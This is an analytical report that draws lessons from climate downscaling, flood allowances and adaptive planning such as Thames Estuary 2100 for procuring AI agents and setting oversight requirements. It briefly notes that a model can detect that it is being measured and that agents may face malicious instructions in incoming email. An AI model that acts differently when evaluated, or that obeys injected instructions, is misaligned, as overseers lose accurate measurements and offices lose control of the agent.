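The Alps probably provide the strongest evidence for regional modelling. Global models project less summer rain there, but a set of regional models projects more over the highest ground. In the regional models, the warming slopes heat and moisten the air, which sets off more showers. Spreading global values over a finer map couldn't turn a decrease into an increase. If the regional models are right, Pielke and Wilby's general claim is wrong for the high Alps.

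Their doubts about circulation have held up better. Doblas-Reyes and colleagues find that regional models can do very little to reduce a global model's large-scale circulation errors. Regional modellers call accurate detail "useless added value" when larger errors make it irrelevant. A regional model may correctly simulate the winds over the Gulf of California, which a coarse model cannot do, and still produce no monsoon rain because the conditions at its edges are wrong.

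In *Projecting regional change*, Hall argues that downscaled changes that come from warming itself are more credible than those that come from shifts in circulation. A planner can therefore put more trust in a projection of higher temperatures in a valley than in one of storms taking a new path.

Regional climate models can get even warming wrong. Summers in western Europe warmed by about 2.3 °C between 1980 and 2022, but 49 regional simulations showed an average of 1.0 °C less warming. Most of the regional models held air pollution constant, although cleaner air had let more sunlight through since the 1980s. This omission accounts for roughly 0.5 °C. The simulations also missed about 0.8 °C from changes in circulation, which may have been natural variation. The models that supplied the boundary conditions overestimated global warming, which offset part of these errors.

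This differs from the failure Pielke and Wilby emphasised, because many global models included the change in pollution but the finer models omitted it. The omission can also be corrected. Doblas-Reyes and colleagues report that adding the pollution trend substantially improved regional simulations of recent European warming.

RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, argued in 2021 that each model in a chain adds information as well as uncertainty, or there would be no reason to include it. It recommended using dynamical and statistical downscaling together, since the first relies on physics and the second on past measurements. That seems right unless both start from the same faulty global projection, in which case their agreement proves little.

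### Usable, accurate and worth the cost

Some of the disagreement is about the word "value." A reader of CSAG's post objected that a crop model would be of little use if run on raw global output. The author agreed that a regional model could make the output usable, and compared it to Google Translate, which can make a message understandable without making it any truer. He thought the danger was concluding that more usable output must also be more accurate.

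Whether usable detail is worth paying for depends on the decision. *Quantifying the Value of Downscaled Climate Model Information for Adaptation Decisions* (Terando, Wootten and colleagues, 2015) examines whether managers should move an endangered tropical bird species to a new habitat. It uses a value-of-information analysis, which compares the result a manager can expect from deciding now with the result they can expect from deciding with better information. The difference is the most the information is worth.

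In initial tests for Puerto Rico, a model with 2 km detail had about the same error as the original global model. When the researchers fed the results into a model of the bird population, the benefit of the finer detail appeared too small to justify its cost compared with other actions. This was an early result for one species on one island, so it doesn't show how often downscaling is worth its cost. But the method of comparing the benefit with the cost would work for almost any decision.

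*Quantifying Information Gain from Dynamic Downscaling Experiments* sets a similar standard, under which a downscaling experiment has value only if it yields more information than people could infer from sources they already have. Downscaling also uses money that could be spent on other things. Lempert (2015), in *Comparing the decision-relevance and utility of alternative ensembles of climate projections*, describes a trade-off between making a model more realistic, often through finer resolution, and covering more of the uncertainties that matter to the decision. For example, a water agency might learn more from fifty low-resolution projections than from two detailed ones.

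Detailed output can also seem more certain than it is. In *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson criticise services that treat the spread of model results as real-world probabilities. One UK service published probabilities on a 25 km grid for quantities such as the change in temperature on London's warmest summer day.

The IPCC itself was more careful. For one high-emissions scenario, its models' 90% range for global temperature rise by 2100 was 2.6 to 4.8 °C. Its experts knew that the models shared weaknesses, so they judged the chance that the true figure would fall in that range to be only 66% or more. This raises the probability of an outcome outside the range by as much as 24 percentage points. Scientists have more confidence in projections of global temperature than of any other quantity, so Thompson and colleagues argue that the probabilities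 given to local projections should be reduced by at least as much.

One comparison combined four global models with six regional ones and checked the pairs against North American weather from 1980 to 2005. The pair that performed best on the monsoon in the southwest performed worst on summer rain in the northeast. A good record on one question therefore did not justify trusting the same models on another.

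Thompson and colleagues propose structured interviews in which experts weigh the model output together with everything else they know. Their example is a Dutch study of how far housing should be from chemical plants. Researchers had only animal data on lethal doses, so they interviewed 27 toxicologists. They also asked the toxicologists questions with known answers and gave more weight to those who did well.

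### Putting AI into the same scheme

To downscale an AI scenario, an analyst would need something to fill each role in the climate procedure. These are the most plausible candidates:

| Climate | AI purchasing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | A long-range scenario, such as the OECD's Progress Continues | Its authors extrapolated trends and asked experts; they had no equations to solve |
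| Boundary conditions | What the scenario implies for any office: task length, price, how often models change | Scenarios may give task length but say little about the rest |
| Observations | Pilot results, correction rates, incident logs | A few months of data, often about a model that the developer has since replaced |
| Local terrain | The office's permissions, software, staff and deadlines | The office may change them during the contract |
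| Regional model | A step-by-step account of how a case moves through the office | It relies on someone's judgement of how staff will behave |

The local details of an office, which correspond to terrain in a climate model, are the easiest part to get right. A purchasing officer can find out without a forecast which databases an agent will be able to write to and how many people check its work. As in the Alps, these details could reverse the general prediction. A more capable agent might reduce the need for supervisors in most offices but increase it in one where a lawyer must approve every letter.

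The statistical method transfers less well. Suppose an office has used three agents in succession (these numbers are also invented). The first could complete 15-minute tasks, and staff had to correct 30% of its letters. The second could complete one-hour tasks, with 20% of letters corrected, and the third four-hour tasks, with 10% corrected. The correction rate falls by ten percentage points each time task length quadruples, a trend that fits all three agents exactly. But extending it gives a rate of zero at 16 hours and an impossible minus 10% at 64 hours.

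A curve that levelled off would avoid the impossible result, but three points aren't enough to determine where it levels off. The fit also fails the other conditions that Doblas-Reyes and colleagues list. Task length may leave out what matters most about a new agent, such as how it handles a malicious instruction in an incoming email. There may also be feedback from the local variable, because staff who see fewer errors may check less carefully, and the correction rate would then fall even if the error rate didn't.

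### Where the analogy breaks

Global and regional climate models share well-tested physics. A regional model can simulate storms incorrectly and still correctly represent how warm air holds more moisture. No comparable law connects the length of tasks an AI agent can complete to the number of mistakes an office will miss, so the analyst has to guess at that relationship, whereas a regional climate model can use physics to calculate how global changes affect local conditions.

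The record for AI agents is also very short. Many offices have used them for a year or less, while the comparison for western Europe covered 43 summers. Even measurements of current models are rough. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is wide. Unlike the weather, a model can also sometimes detect that it is being measured.

People also react to AI forecasts quickly enough to make them wrong. A developer that reads about dangerous agents may add safeguards, or may hurry to release its own before a competitor does. Criminals may attack whichever agents offices are buying. People react to climate projections too, but their reactions affect the climate mainly through emissions. Modellers treat emissions as an explicit assumption, and changes in them take decades to have much effect. People can react to an AI forecast before a contract reaches its first option year.

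The mountains in a climate model stay fixed during the simulation, but an AI product may change within months. A transfer function that an office fits in January may describe an AI model that the developer retires in June.

The last difference is that AI buyers help create the hazard. An office that lets an agent issue payments creates a new way to lose money, whereas a town that buys a pump doesn't change its rainfall. A large enough buyer might even influence what developers build, a kind of feedback that one-way nesting leaves out. Buyers' influence on the hazard makes prediction harder, but it also gives the officer some control. If the contract never gives an agent payment authority, nobody has to forecast how much damage the agent could do with it.

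### What carries over

Climate scientists' habits for handling weak estimates are more useful to AI analysts than downscaling itself, which doesn't give them a way to calculate local numbers. A document that presented such numbers with the precision of climate projections would mislead its readers.

One habit is to check the global source before refining anything. Models have probably already passed the 2030 figure for software tasks in Progress Stalls, and a staffing plan based on that scenario would repeat the error however carefully the officer had studied the office. If the officer wrote the scenario's name and date beside every figure derived from it, a successor could at least see which figures to throw out.

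Hall's distinction probably has a counterpart in AI too. Some consequences follow fairly directly from greater capability. For example, an agent that works longer without help will take more actions between human checks. Other consequences, such as whether a particular developer will still be in business in 2029, depend on how companies and governments respond to one another. The direct consequences are a better basis for requirements. For the rest, an agency could interview experts as Thompson and colleagues recommend, and include some questions whose answers it can check against its own incident logs, to see whose judgement deserves more weight.

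Value-of-information analysis would also save some work. If an officer would require the same stop command under all four OECD scenarios, a more detailed forecast has no value for that requirement. It might still be worth paying for if it would change the length of the contract.

The most useful lesson is Pielke and Wilby's advice to use uncertain projections for sensitivity tests. Climate adaptation now has methods based on this idea that start from the decision, though some authorities publish fixed design margins instead. An office can run a simple sensitivity test using only facts about its own work. Suppose an agent sends 20 letters an hour, and staff can recall and correct at most 200 before a legal deadline. If a fault begins just after a review, staff can still correct all the affected letters in time if the next review comes within 10 hours.

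The officer could therefore require a review every 10 hours. But if the developer replaces the model with one that sends 100 letters an hour, the office would reach its limit in two hours, and the requirement would no longer protect it. Requiring the system to pause after 200 unreviewed letters would work at either speed.

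## Safety allowances: turning a projection into a number in a specification

An engineer who designs flood protection for new houses in England looks up an allowance, a fixed margin that an authority publishes and a designer adds to present conditions to cover future change. The engineer doesn't run a climate model or choose between scenarios. Allowances are probably the clearest example of how long-range projections reach the people who write specifications, though the projections behind them share the weaknesses of downscaling.

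### From climate projections to a percentage

The UK's current climate projections, UKCP18, came out in November 2018. The Environment Agency, the public body that advises on flood risk in England, commissioned the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology to work out what the projected rainfall would do to rivers. Kay, Rudd and colleagues (2023), in *Climate change and fluvial flood peaks*, describe the method:

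1. They divided the larger rivers of Great Britain into over 12,000 cells, each 1 km square.
2. For each cell, they used a river model to calculate how the flood peak would respond to many different changes in rainfall. The result is a "response surface," in effect a look-up chart for that stretch of river.
3. They placed 3,000 UKCP18 projections on each chart and read off the change in flood peak for every one.
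4. They ranked the changes by size to get percentiles. At the 70th percentile, 70% of the projections give a smaller change.

The second step is the kind of sensitivity test that Pielke and Wilby recommend. It doesn't depend on any particular projection, so researchers can keep the charts and lay newer projections over them. Kay and colleagues did this with UKCP18 and its 2009 predecessor and got similar regional results.

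The Environment Agency then discarded most of the local detail. According to its *Climate change and fluvial flood peaks supplementary report* (2023), area teams warned that with 1 km cells, neighbouring sites could get very different figures, and disputes about them would take up everyone's time. Averages for whole river basin districts were too coarse, because many cells were at least 10% above the average. The agency settled on one figure for each management catchment. A district has up to 16 catchments, and most cells are within 10% of their catchment's figure.

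The agency also chose a high emissions scenario, RCP8.5, partly to leave a margin for places where the catchment average is too low. The percentiles describe the spread of projections under that scenario, so a 95th percentile figure does not have a 5% chance of being too small.

Scientists could dispute each of these choices, but a designer doesn't have to join the argument. A designer who is later blamed for a flood can also point to the published figure. Fear of blame discouraged US water managers from using forecasts, but here it gives designers a reason to use the projections.

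### Reading the table

The Environment Agency's *Flood risk assessments* guidance tells developers which figure to use. They find the site's management catchment on a map, then choose the period that covers the building's lifetime: the "2020s" (2015 to 2039), the "2050s" (2040 to 2069) or the "2080s" (2070 to 2125). The figure also depends on the flood zone and on how much harm a flood would do to the building's users.

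| Development | River flow allowance |
|---|---|
| Houses, shops and most other buildings | Central (50th percentile) |
| Essential infrastructure | Higher central (70th percentile) |
| Some very large projects and new settlements, as an extra test | Upper end (95th percentile) |

In flood zone 3b, where the risk is greatest, planners should not permit houses at all.

Suppose a developer wants to build houses in the Hull and East Riding catchment, beside a river whose design flood today peaks at 50 cubic metres per second (an invented figure). The guidance treats houses as lasting at least 100 years, so the developer needs the 2080s figure. The central allowance is 20%, according to the Environment Agency's *Peak river flow climate change allowances by management catchment* (2021):

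50 × 1.20 = 60 cubic metres per second

An engineer puts the 60 into a model of the river channel to get a water level, and the architect sets the floors above that level. For an extreme case in the West Cornwall and the Fal catchment, the upper end allowance is 105%, which would raise the same starting flow to 102.5. Part of the difference arises because the first allowance is a 50th percentile and the second is a 95th. Geography probably explains some of the rest, since the Met Office reports larger increases in western Britain than in the east.

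An early version of the table gave Hull and East Riding 2% instead of 20%. The agency corrected it within about seven months, but anyone who used the table before then would have designed for 51 cubic metres per second. An error in a shared table can affect every design that relies on it.

### What the allowances achieved

*Climate change and peak river flows*, a government case study by Kay, Rudd and colleagues about their own research, reports that over 96% of planning decisions in 2023–24 followed flood risk advice based on the updated guidance, and credits this with protecting 60,000 homes. The Environment Agency's *Flood and coastal erosion risk management report* (2025) gives a figure of at least 55,000 homes for the following year, and estimates that every £1 spent on planning advice avoids around £12 of future flood damage.

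For 2024–25, the percentage covers only the 2,673 recorded decisions on applications to which the agency had objected because of flood risk. Councils followed its advice in 2,571 of them, or 96%, although a table in the same report gives the share as "over 99%". Those applications included 55,528 homes, of which councils approved 301 against the advice. The "at least 55,000" appears to be the other 55,227. Nobody knows how many of those homes developers would have made safe anyway.

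The figures also cover flood advice as a whole, including where to build as well as how much climate change to allow for. The Environment Agency's *How to use the list of planning objections* (2025) gives the same "over 96%" for 2016 to 2025 as for the latest year, although the catchment allowances for rivers were introduced only in 2021. The agency has recorded outcomes for about 68% of the applications, a sample it considers broadly representative.

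This is good evidence that councils act on flood advice, but only weak evidence that the allowances have reduced damage, which can't be proved until the floods of the 2080s. The allowances did, however, get a projection into routine use.

### Two feet, or three

The United States tried a simpler margin. Since 1977, an executive order has required federal agencies to take account of the "base flood," which has a 1% chance of happening in any year, when they build or finance construction in a floodplain. The Mitigation Framework Leadership Group, a body of senior officials, wrote the *Federal Flood Risk Management Standard* to add protection above that level. The standard applies to new buildings and to improvements that cost at least half the building's value. It offers three methods:

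- Climate-informed science: the agency uses the best available data on current and future flooding at the site. The standard prefers this method where the data exist.
- Freeboard: the agency adds 2 feet to the base flood elevation, the height that water reaches in the base flood, or 3 feet for a critical project.
- The 500-year flood: the agency uses the height of a flood that has a 0.2% chance of happening in any year.

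A project is critical if even a slight chance of flooding is too great, as with a hospital. If the base flood reaches 10 feet above the local reference level (another invented figure), a federally funded library has to withstand water at 12 feet and a hospital at 13. The margin also widens the area where the standard applies. If the ground rises one foot every 100 feet, the edge of the floodplain moves outwards by 200 feet for the library and 300 feet for the hospital.

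Adding two feet is attractive mainly because it requires no projection. The drawback is that the margin is the same on a broad plain, where floodwater spreads out, and in a narrow valley, where a modest increase in flow can raise the water by more than two feet.

President Obama created the standard by executive order in 2015. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, 2025), President Trump revoked it in 2017, President Biden reinstated it in 2021, and Trump revoked it again on 20 January 2025. Each reversal came in the first year of a new presidency. FEMA had issued final regulations to implement the standard in July 2024, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *FEMA Issues Final Rule and Policy Guidance on Flood Risk Management* describes, but these did little to protect the margin once the order was revoked, and FEMA stopped applying the standard in March 2025.

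A five-year contract signed in 2015 or 2021 would have outlasted the policy in force at signing. Among unfinished projects, FEMA dropped the margin for those still awaiting environmental review, but those that had completed it kept their conditions unless the recipient asked to remove them. This suggests that a procurement officer who wants a margin to survive a change of government should write the number into the contract, not just refer to a policy.

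### Why designers could use these numbers

The two programmes suggest four conditions for a usable allowance:

- An accepted quantity. Engineers already calculated peak flows and base flood elevations and largely agreed on how to do it. The allowance added one line of arithmetic.
- An authority that publishes the figure. Designers in England may use other data if local evidence supports it, but the Environment Agency may ask them to explain why.
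- A duty to use it. The Environment Agency checks flood risk assessments for the allowances, and US agencies applied the standard to projects that needed federal money.
- A revision cycle. The Environment Agency (2022) replaced a single national set of rainfall allowances with catchment figures that May. In Scotland, where designers traditionally added 20% to peak flows, SEPA's *Flood Risk Management and Climate Change* reports that this figure is no longer conservative.

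England's allowances meet all four. The US standard had yearly reviews and updates at least every five years, but the duty to use it depended on the president. Two flood programmes are a small sample, and both had decades of flood engineering to build on.

### Growth over a 60-month contract

An AI allowance could work like the English one, by multiplying a measure of what today's system can do by a published factor. If the measure doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(60/*d*) over a 60-month contract. The first two rows below use round numbers for illustration and are not forecasts. The others extrapolate from doubling times for task length in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

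| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 36 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (illustration) | 3 | 35 | 380 |
| 4 months (illustration) | 8 | 510 | 33,000 |
| 196 days (METR, 2019 to 2025) | 4 | 48 | 640 |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 7 | 330 | 16,000 |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 17 | 5,100 | 1.5 million |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, and that rounding alone accounts for the difference between 640 and 380.

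The two illustrations give 380 and 33,000 times today's capability, which are 86 times apart. In the flood example, the design flow for an extreme case in West Cornwall was only 1.7 times the one for an ordinary house near Hull. A builder can pay for protection against the higher flow, but no supplier could price a requirement to cope with anything between 380 and 33,000 times today's capability. The larger factor hardly means anything in a specification, because applying it to the 16 hours that METR estimated for an early Claude Mythos Preview gives a task that would take one expert about 260 working years.

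Four months is probably the better guide to the present rate, at least for software, though even that may be too slow. METR's figure since 2023 is close to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that a separate METR study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That study used a different index, so the two rates can't simply be multiplied.

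Progress also varies by type of work. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and concluded that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. A factor that suits an agent writing code could be far too high for one deciding difficult applications.

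### Could AI have an allowance?

Task length is AI's closest equivalent to peak flow, but it isn't yet an accepted measure. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more.

Multiplying task length is also less meaningful than multiplying a river's flow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

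The trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, allows for uncertainty in the human times and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. But even a 10% change in the doubling time makes a large difference over a long contract. Over 60 months, growth is about 100,000-fold with a doubling time of 3.6 months and about 13,000-fold with 4.4 months, which are 10% below and above 4 months.

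Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark exaggerates what AI can do at work. He compares estimates of METR task length with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This suggests that a buyer can't apply the benchmark number to ordinary office work. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because Naam's estimates come partly from another index.

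It is also unclear who would publish the allowance. METR, a non-profit, says it has limited capacity and may skip releases. In May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR also depends on developers for access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. By contrast, anyone can look up the results behind the English allowances for a single stretch of river. A government institute could publish the allowance instead, but it would probably need a legal right to see developers' evidence and to publish its conclusions.

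Requiring buyers to use an allowance would be the easiest condition to meet, since a government can instruct its own buyers. The next government can withdraw the instruction just as easily, as happened with the flood standard.

Revising allowances for AI would be much harder. England took 32 months to get from UKCP18 to the new river allowances, which did little harm because the regional results had barely changed. In 32 months, a capability that doubles every four months grows 256-fold. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how quickly a careful forecast can become outdated. On 14 January, her median forecast for the longest task length at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By 5 March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task length at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works there, considered her forecast much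 too conservative.

A five-year capability allowance therefore looks infeasible, but a six-month one might not be. The doubling times in the table imply growth of between about 2 and 4 times over six months, which a designer could feasibly cover. Twice a year, an authority could publish a growth factor for quantities that depend on how much an agent does between checks, such as log storage or the number of outputs that staff must be able to recall. It would first have to test whether these quantities grow with task length. An officer could then apply the latest factor when deciding whether to renew.

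### Fixed tiers of risk

A cruder alternative is to sort purchases into a few tiers and attach fixed safeguards to each. The US flood standard does this by separating critical projects from others, and that distinction has outlasted the extra feet of elevation. After the rescission, FEMA went back to using the 500-year flood for critical projects and the 100-year flood for the rest.

Tiers based on the consequences of a failure don't require a growth rate. The standard lists questions that help an agency decide whether a project is critical, and those questions have plausible counterparts for an AI agent.

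| Question about a building | Possible counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Would flooding make the disaster worse, as at a liquefied gas terminal? | Could a failure spread to systems outside the office? |
| Could the occupants get out in the time a flood warning gives them? | Could staff stop the agent before it does serious harm? |
| Would a flood destroy irreplaceable records or knock out utilities? | Could the agent destroy records or interrupt services that the office can't restore? |

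An officer can answer these questions mostly from facts about the office. If every answer is no, the agent might need only logs and a stop command. If any answer is yes, it might also need a person's approval for each irreversible action.

Tiers also have weaknesses. Federal agencies decide for themselves whether a project is critical, and an office in a hurry has a reason to decide that it isn't. Tiers can also be based on the wrong criterion, as in the US cities that sorted AI purchases by price. Two agents on either side of a boundary may pose nearly the same risk but face very different requirements.

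For AI, the most serious problem is that a product can become too capable for its tier. A hospital remains a hospital, but a developer may replace the model inside a letter-writing agent with one that can get into databases the office never meant it to reach. The officer would need to answer the questions again whenever the model or its permissions change, based on what the new version can do.

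## Measures that hold across scenarios, and triggers for the rest

A trigger is an observable condition that sets off an action, with both agreed in advance. A simple example is an instruction to reassess an AI agent's risk tier whenever its model changes. Climate planners pair triggers with low-regret measures, which are worth their cost whichever scenario comes about. They take the low-regret measures now and use triggers to decide when to do the rest. Triggers and low-regret measures both belong to a family of planning methods in which planners start with a decision and work out which futures would make it fail.

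### Beginning with the decision

Climate planners traditionally begin with projections, work out the local impacts and then design measures to cope with them. Uncertainty grows at every step, and Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, say that comparing the options can become unworkable. Maier (2025), in *Shifting from modelling changes in climate to better understanding risks*, blames this approach for "decision paralysis", because the projected changes often have little to do with the changes that would make a system fail.

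The alternative methods suit what planners call deep uncertainty. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* (2016) uses the term for cases where the parties don't know, or can't agree on, how far the system extends, which outcomes matter most or how likely the possible futures are. All three conditions apply to AI over a five-year contract.

Decision scaling, which Casey Brown and other water engineers developed, puts a sensitivity test before the projections. It has three steps:

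1. Planners agree with the people who run the system what would count as failure, such as a reservoir falling below a minimum level.
2. They run the test on many combinations of conditions, such as several degrees of warming with both wetter and drier weather, and mark the ones in which the system fails.
3. Only then do they look at climate projections, to judge how plausible the failing combinations are.

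Wilby, Dawson and colleagues (2014), in *The Statistical DownScaling Model*, ran this kind of stress test on winter flooding in Ireland's Boyne catchment. They generated daily rainfall series by changing how often it rains, how much falls and how variable it is, without taking the changes from a climate model. The test showed the conditions in which existing flood allowances might be too small, so a stress test can also check an allowance.

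An office could use a spreadsheet to do the same for an AI agent. Suppose the agent decides on applications, and staff can correct at most 60 decisions a day (all figures are invented). The table shows how many decisions need correcting each day.

| Applications a day | 20% wrong | 10% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 400 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 800 | 160 | 80 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 320 | 160 | 80 |

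Staff can cope with the 40 errors a day from an agent that decides 200 applications and gets 20% wrong, but not with the 80 from an agent that decides 1,600 and gets 5% wrong. So a requirement for accuracy alone would not protect the office. The officer could consult the OECD scenarios to judge whether 1,600 a day is plausible by 2029, or could skip that question and require the agent to stop taking applications once 60 corrections are waiting.

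Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, compares several plans across many futures:

1. Analysts and decision-makers list the plans, the uncertainties and the measures of success, and build a model that connects them.
2. They run every plan through hundreds or thousands of futures without deciding how likely each one is.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which a promising plan does badly.
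4. They compare the plans' strengths and weaknesses, revise the weak ones and run the futures again.

A common way to compare plans is by regret, which is a plan's cost in a given future minus the cost of the best plan for that future. Here are three ways to buy the same agent, with invented costs in thousands of dollars and the regret in brackets.

| Contract | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Office has to switch the agent off |
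|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for five years | 500 (0) | 700 (60) | 1,500 (750) |
| Five years with a right to leave | 560 (60) | 640 (0) | 800 (50) |
| New competition every year | 700 (200) | 650 (10) | 750 (0) |

The contract with a right to leave is the cheapest option in only one scenario, but it never costs more than 60 above the cheapest. Officers need to consider probabilities only at the end, if at all. If a stall and a switch-off were the only two possibilities, the right to leave would cost 60 extra in a stall and save 700 in a switch-off, so it would save money on average once the chance of a switch-off passed about 8%. An officer who can't say whether that chance is 10% or 40% can still choose this contract, because both figures are above 8%.

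These methods still require judgement. Somebody has to decide which futures to include, and the model used to estimate the cost of each future is much less reliable for an AI agent than for a reservoir.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Planners who use adaptive pathways also consider timing. They arrange measures in sequence and work out how long each will hold, what could follow it and how early they would have to start it. The best-known example is the plan for London's tidal flood defences. These protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), and include 330 km of walls and embankments. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, closes when a North Sea storm threatens to push a high tide up the river. Its designers expected it to give full protection until 2030.

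Reeder and Ranger describe how the project team worked between 2002 and 2009. Reeder was at the Environment Agency, so this is partly an insider's account. Their nine steps come down to the following:

1. The team established how well the existing defences protected the estuary.
2. It set a deliberately pessimistic upper limit for the rise in extreme water levels by 2100, which was 4.2 m.
3. It looked for thresholds below that limit, such as the level at which the Barrier would no longer stop a storm tide with a 0.1% chance of happening in any year.
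4. It listed measures that could deal with each threshold, noted how long they would last and checked them against other concerns, such as wildlife and new housing.
5. It assembled the measures into routes through the century.
6. It compared the routes' costs and benefits at the most likely rate of change, then at other rates.
7. It recommended a route and the indicators to watch, so that its successors could speed up, slow down or switch.

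Meanwhile, climate researchers cut the upper limit of the projected rise from 4.2 m to 2.7 m and put the most likely rise at 0.9 m, but the near-term recommendations did not change. This is strong evidence that the plan didn't depend on any one projection, at least for its first decades.

The original plan had four main options for the end of the century. The agency could improve the existing Barrier, which would cope with a rise of about 2.3 m. It could also create areas to store floodwater, build a new barrier downstream, or build one with locks and a second set of gates so that it could close for ordinary high tides too. All four began with maintaining and raising the existing defences, so nobody had to choose between them yet.

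Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the thresholds for each upgrade. Heights are measured from the national reference level, and the "0.1% level" is the water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year.

| Upgrade | Threshold | Original deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences by 0.3 to 0.6 m | 0.1% level at Southend passes 5.24 m | 2040 | 2040 |
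| Raise upstream defences by 0.5 m | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2065 | 2050 |
| Improve or replace the Barrier; raise downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 m | 0.1% level at the Barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences by another 0.5 m | 50 closures a year again | 2100 | 2090 |

Closures are limited because staff need time to maintain the gates. Higher walls upstream let the Environment Agency admit higher tides and close the Barrier less often. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the current deadlines and explains that they may move but the required heights will not, so if the sea rises faster than expected, engineers build the same wall sooner.

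Each upgrade also has a lead time, the period between deciding on it and having it in operation. The planners find the decision point by subtracting the lead time from the date when they expect to reach the threshold. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), an early account of the method, adds that the decision point must allow for uncertainty. For the Barrier, the agency needs the chosen option working by 2070 and has to choose by 2040, a lead time of 30 years. Keeping every option open until then costs money, because the agency needs rights to land for each one, including a new barrier that might go somewhere within two areas of 4 and 7 square kilometres.

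The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, Barrier closures and public attitudes to flood risk. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The 2021 review found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year since 1990.

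Closures turned out to be a noisy indicator. The Barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14 but more than ten times in only two other years, and the Environment Agency found no statistically significant increase. A trigger of 50 closures in any single year would have committed London to raising its upstream walls decades early. The number of closures also depends on how the agency uses the Barrier. It sometimes closes the Barrier to reduce river flooding in west London, and its *West London Communities Information Page* (2023) warns that continuing to do so would make the Barrier less reliable for its original purpose. The plan proposes ending this use by 2035.

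The first full update, in 2023, brought the upstream deadline forward by 15 years and the choice about the Barrier forward from 2050 to 2040. The deadline for having the new option in place stayed at 2070, but the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that planning and approval need the extra time. The agency also lengthened the planning period for downstream upgrades from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The first version of the plan had apparently handled uncertainty about administration less well than uncertainty about the sea.

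In August 2026, officials told ministers that the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates close more often than anticipated, according to Greenwich Wire (2026), which cited the Financial Times. IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* gives the cost as at least £20 billion. With a 30-year lead time, the decision point would fall between 2020 and 2030, so it may already have passed. The agency could perhaps shorten the lead time, but a flexible plan doesn't guarantee enough time to change course.

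The agency also depends on others to act, because it maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length. In London, an 1879 law lets it repair a neglected wall and bill the owner, but elsewhere it has no express power to force owners to do the work. On the evidence so far, the plan has worked well for revising dates, but nobody has yet had to make the expensive choice it postponed.

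### Low-regret measures

The Environment Agency has been repairing its existing defences while the larger choice is pending. Its *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme* describes early investment, completed in March 2025, in walls, embankments and barriers. These repairs were low-regret because London needs sound defences however fast the sea rises.

A planner can test whether a measure is low-regret by asking whether it would still be worth its cost in the scenario where it is least useful. For most AI safeguards, that scenario is Progress Stalls. Limiting an agent to the databases it needs probably passes, since even a mediocre agent can leak records. The right to leave in the contract example doesn't pass, because it costs 60 extra if progress stalls. It is better described as insurance, which may be well worth buying, but the officer has to justify it by the risk it covers.

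The "low-regret" label is easy to abuse. Wilby and colleagues observe that decision-makers facing a bewildering range of projections often default to low-regret choices. If an office requires logs and a stop command and then declares itself ready for any future, it has only postponed the harder questions.

### Do safeguards against present harms also prevent catastrophe?

If safeguards against today's errors and fraud also protected against catastrophe, officers could justify them without relying on scenarios for 2030. Several writers think this overlap should be used more. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it is a mistake to divide the debate into near-term and long-term camps. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Stix and Maas proposed "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people back the same policy for different reasons. For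 example, a fraud team and a colleague worried about loss of control could both support requiring detailed logs without agreeing on which risk matters more.

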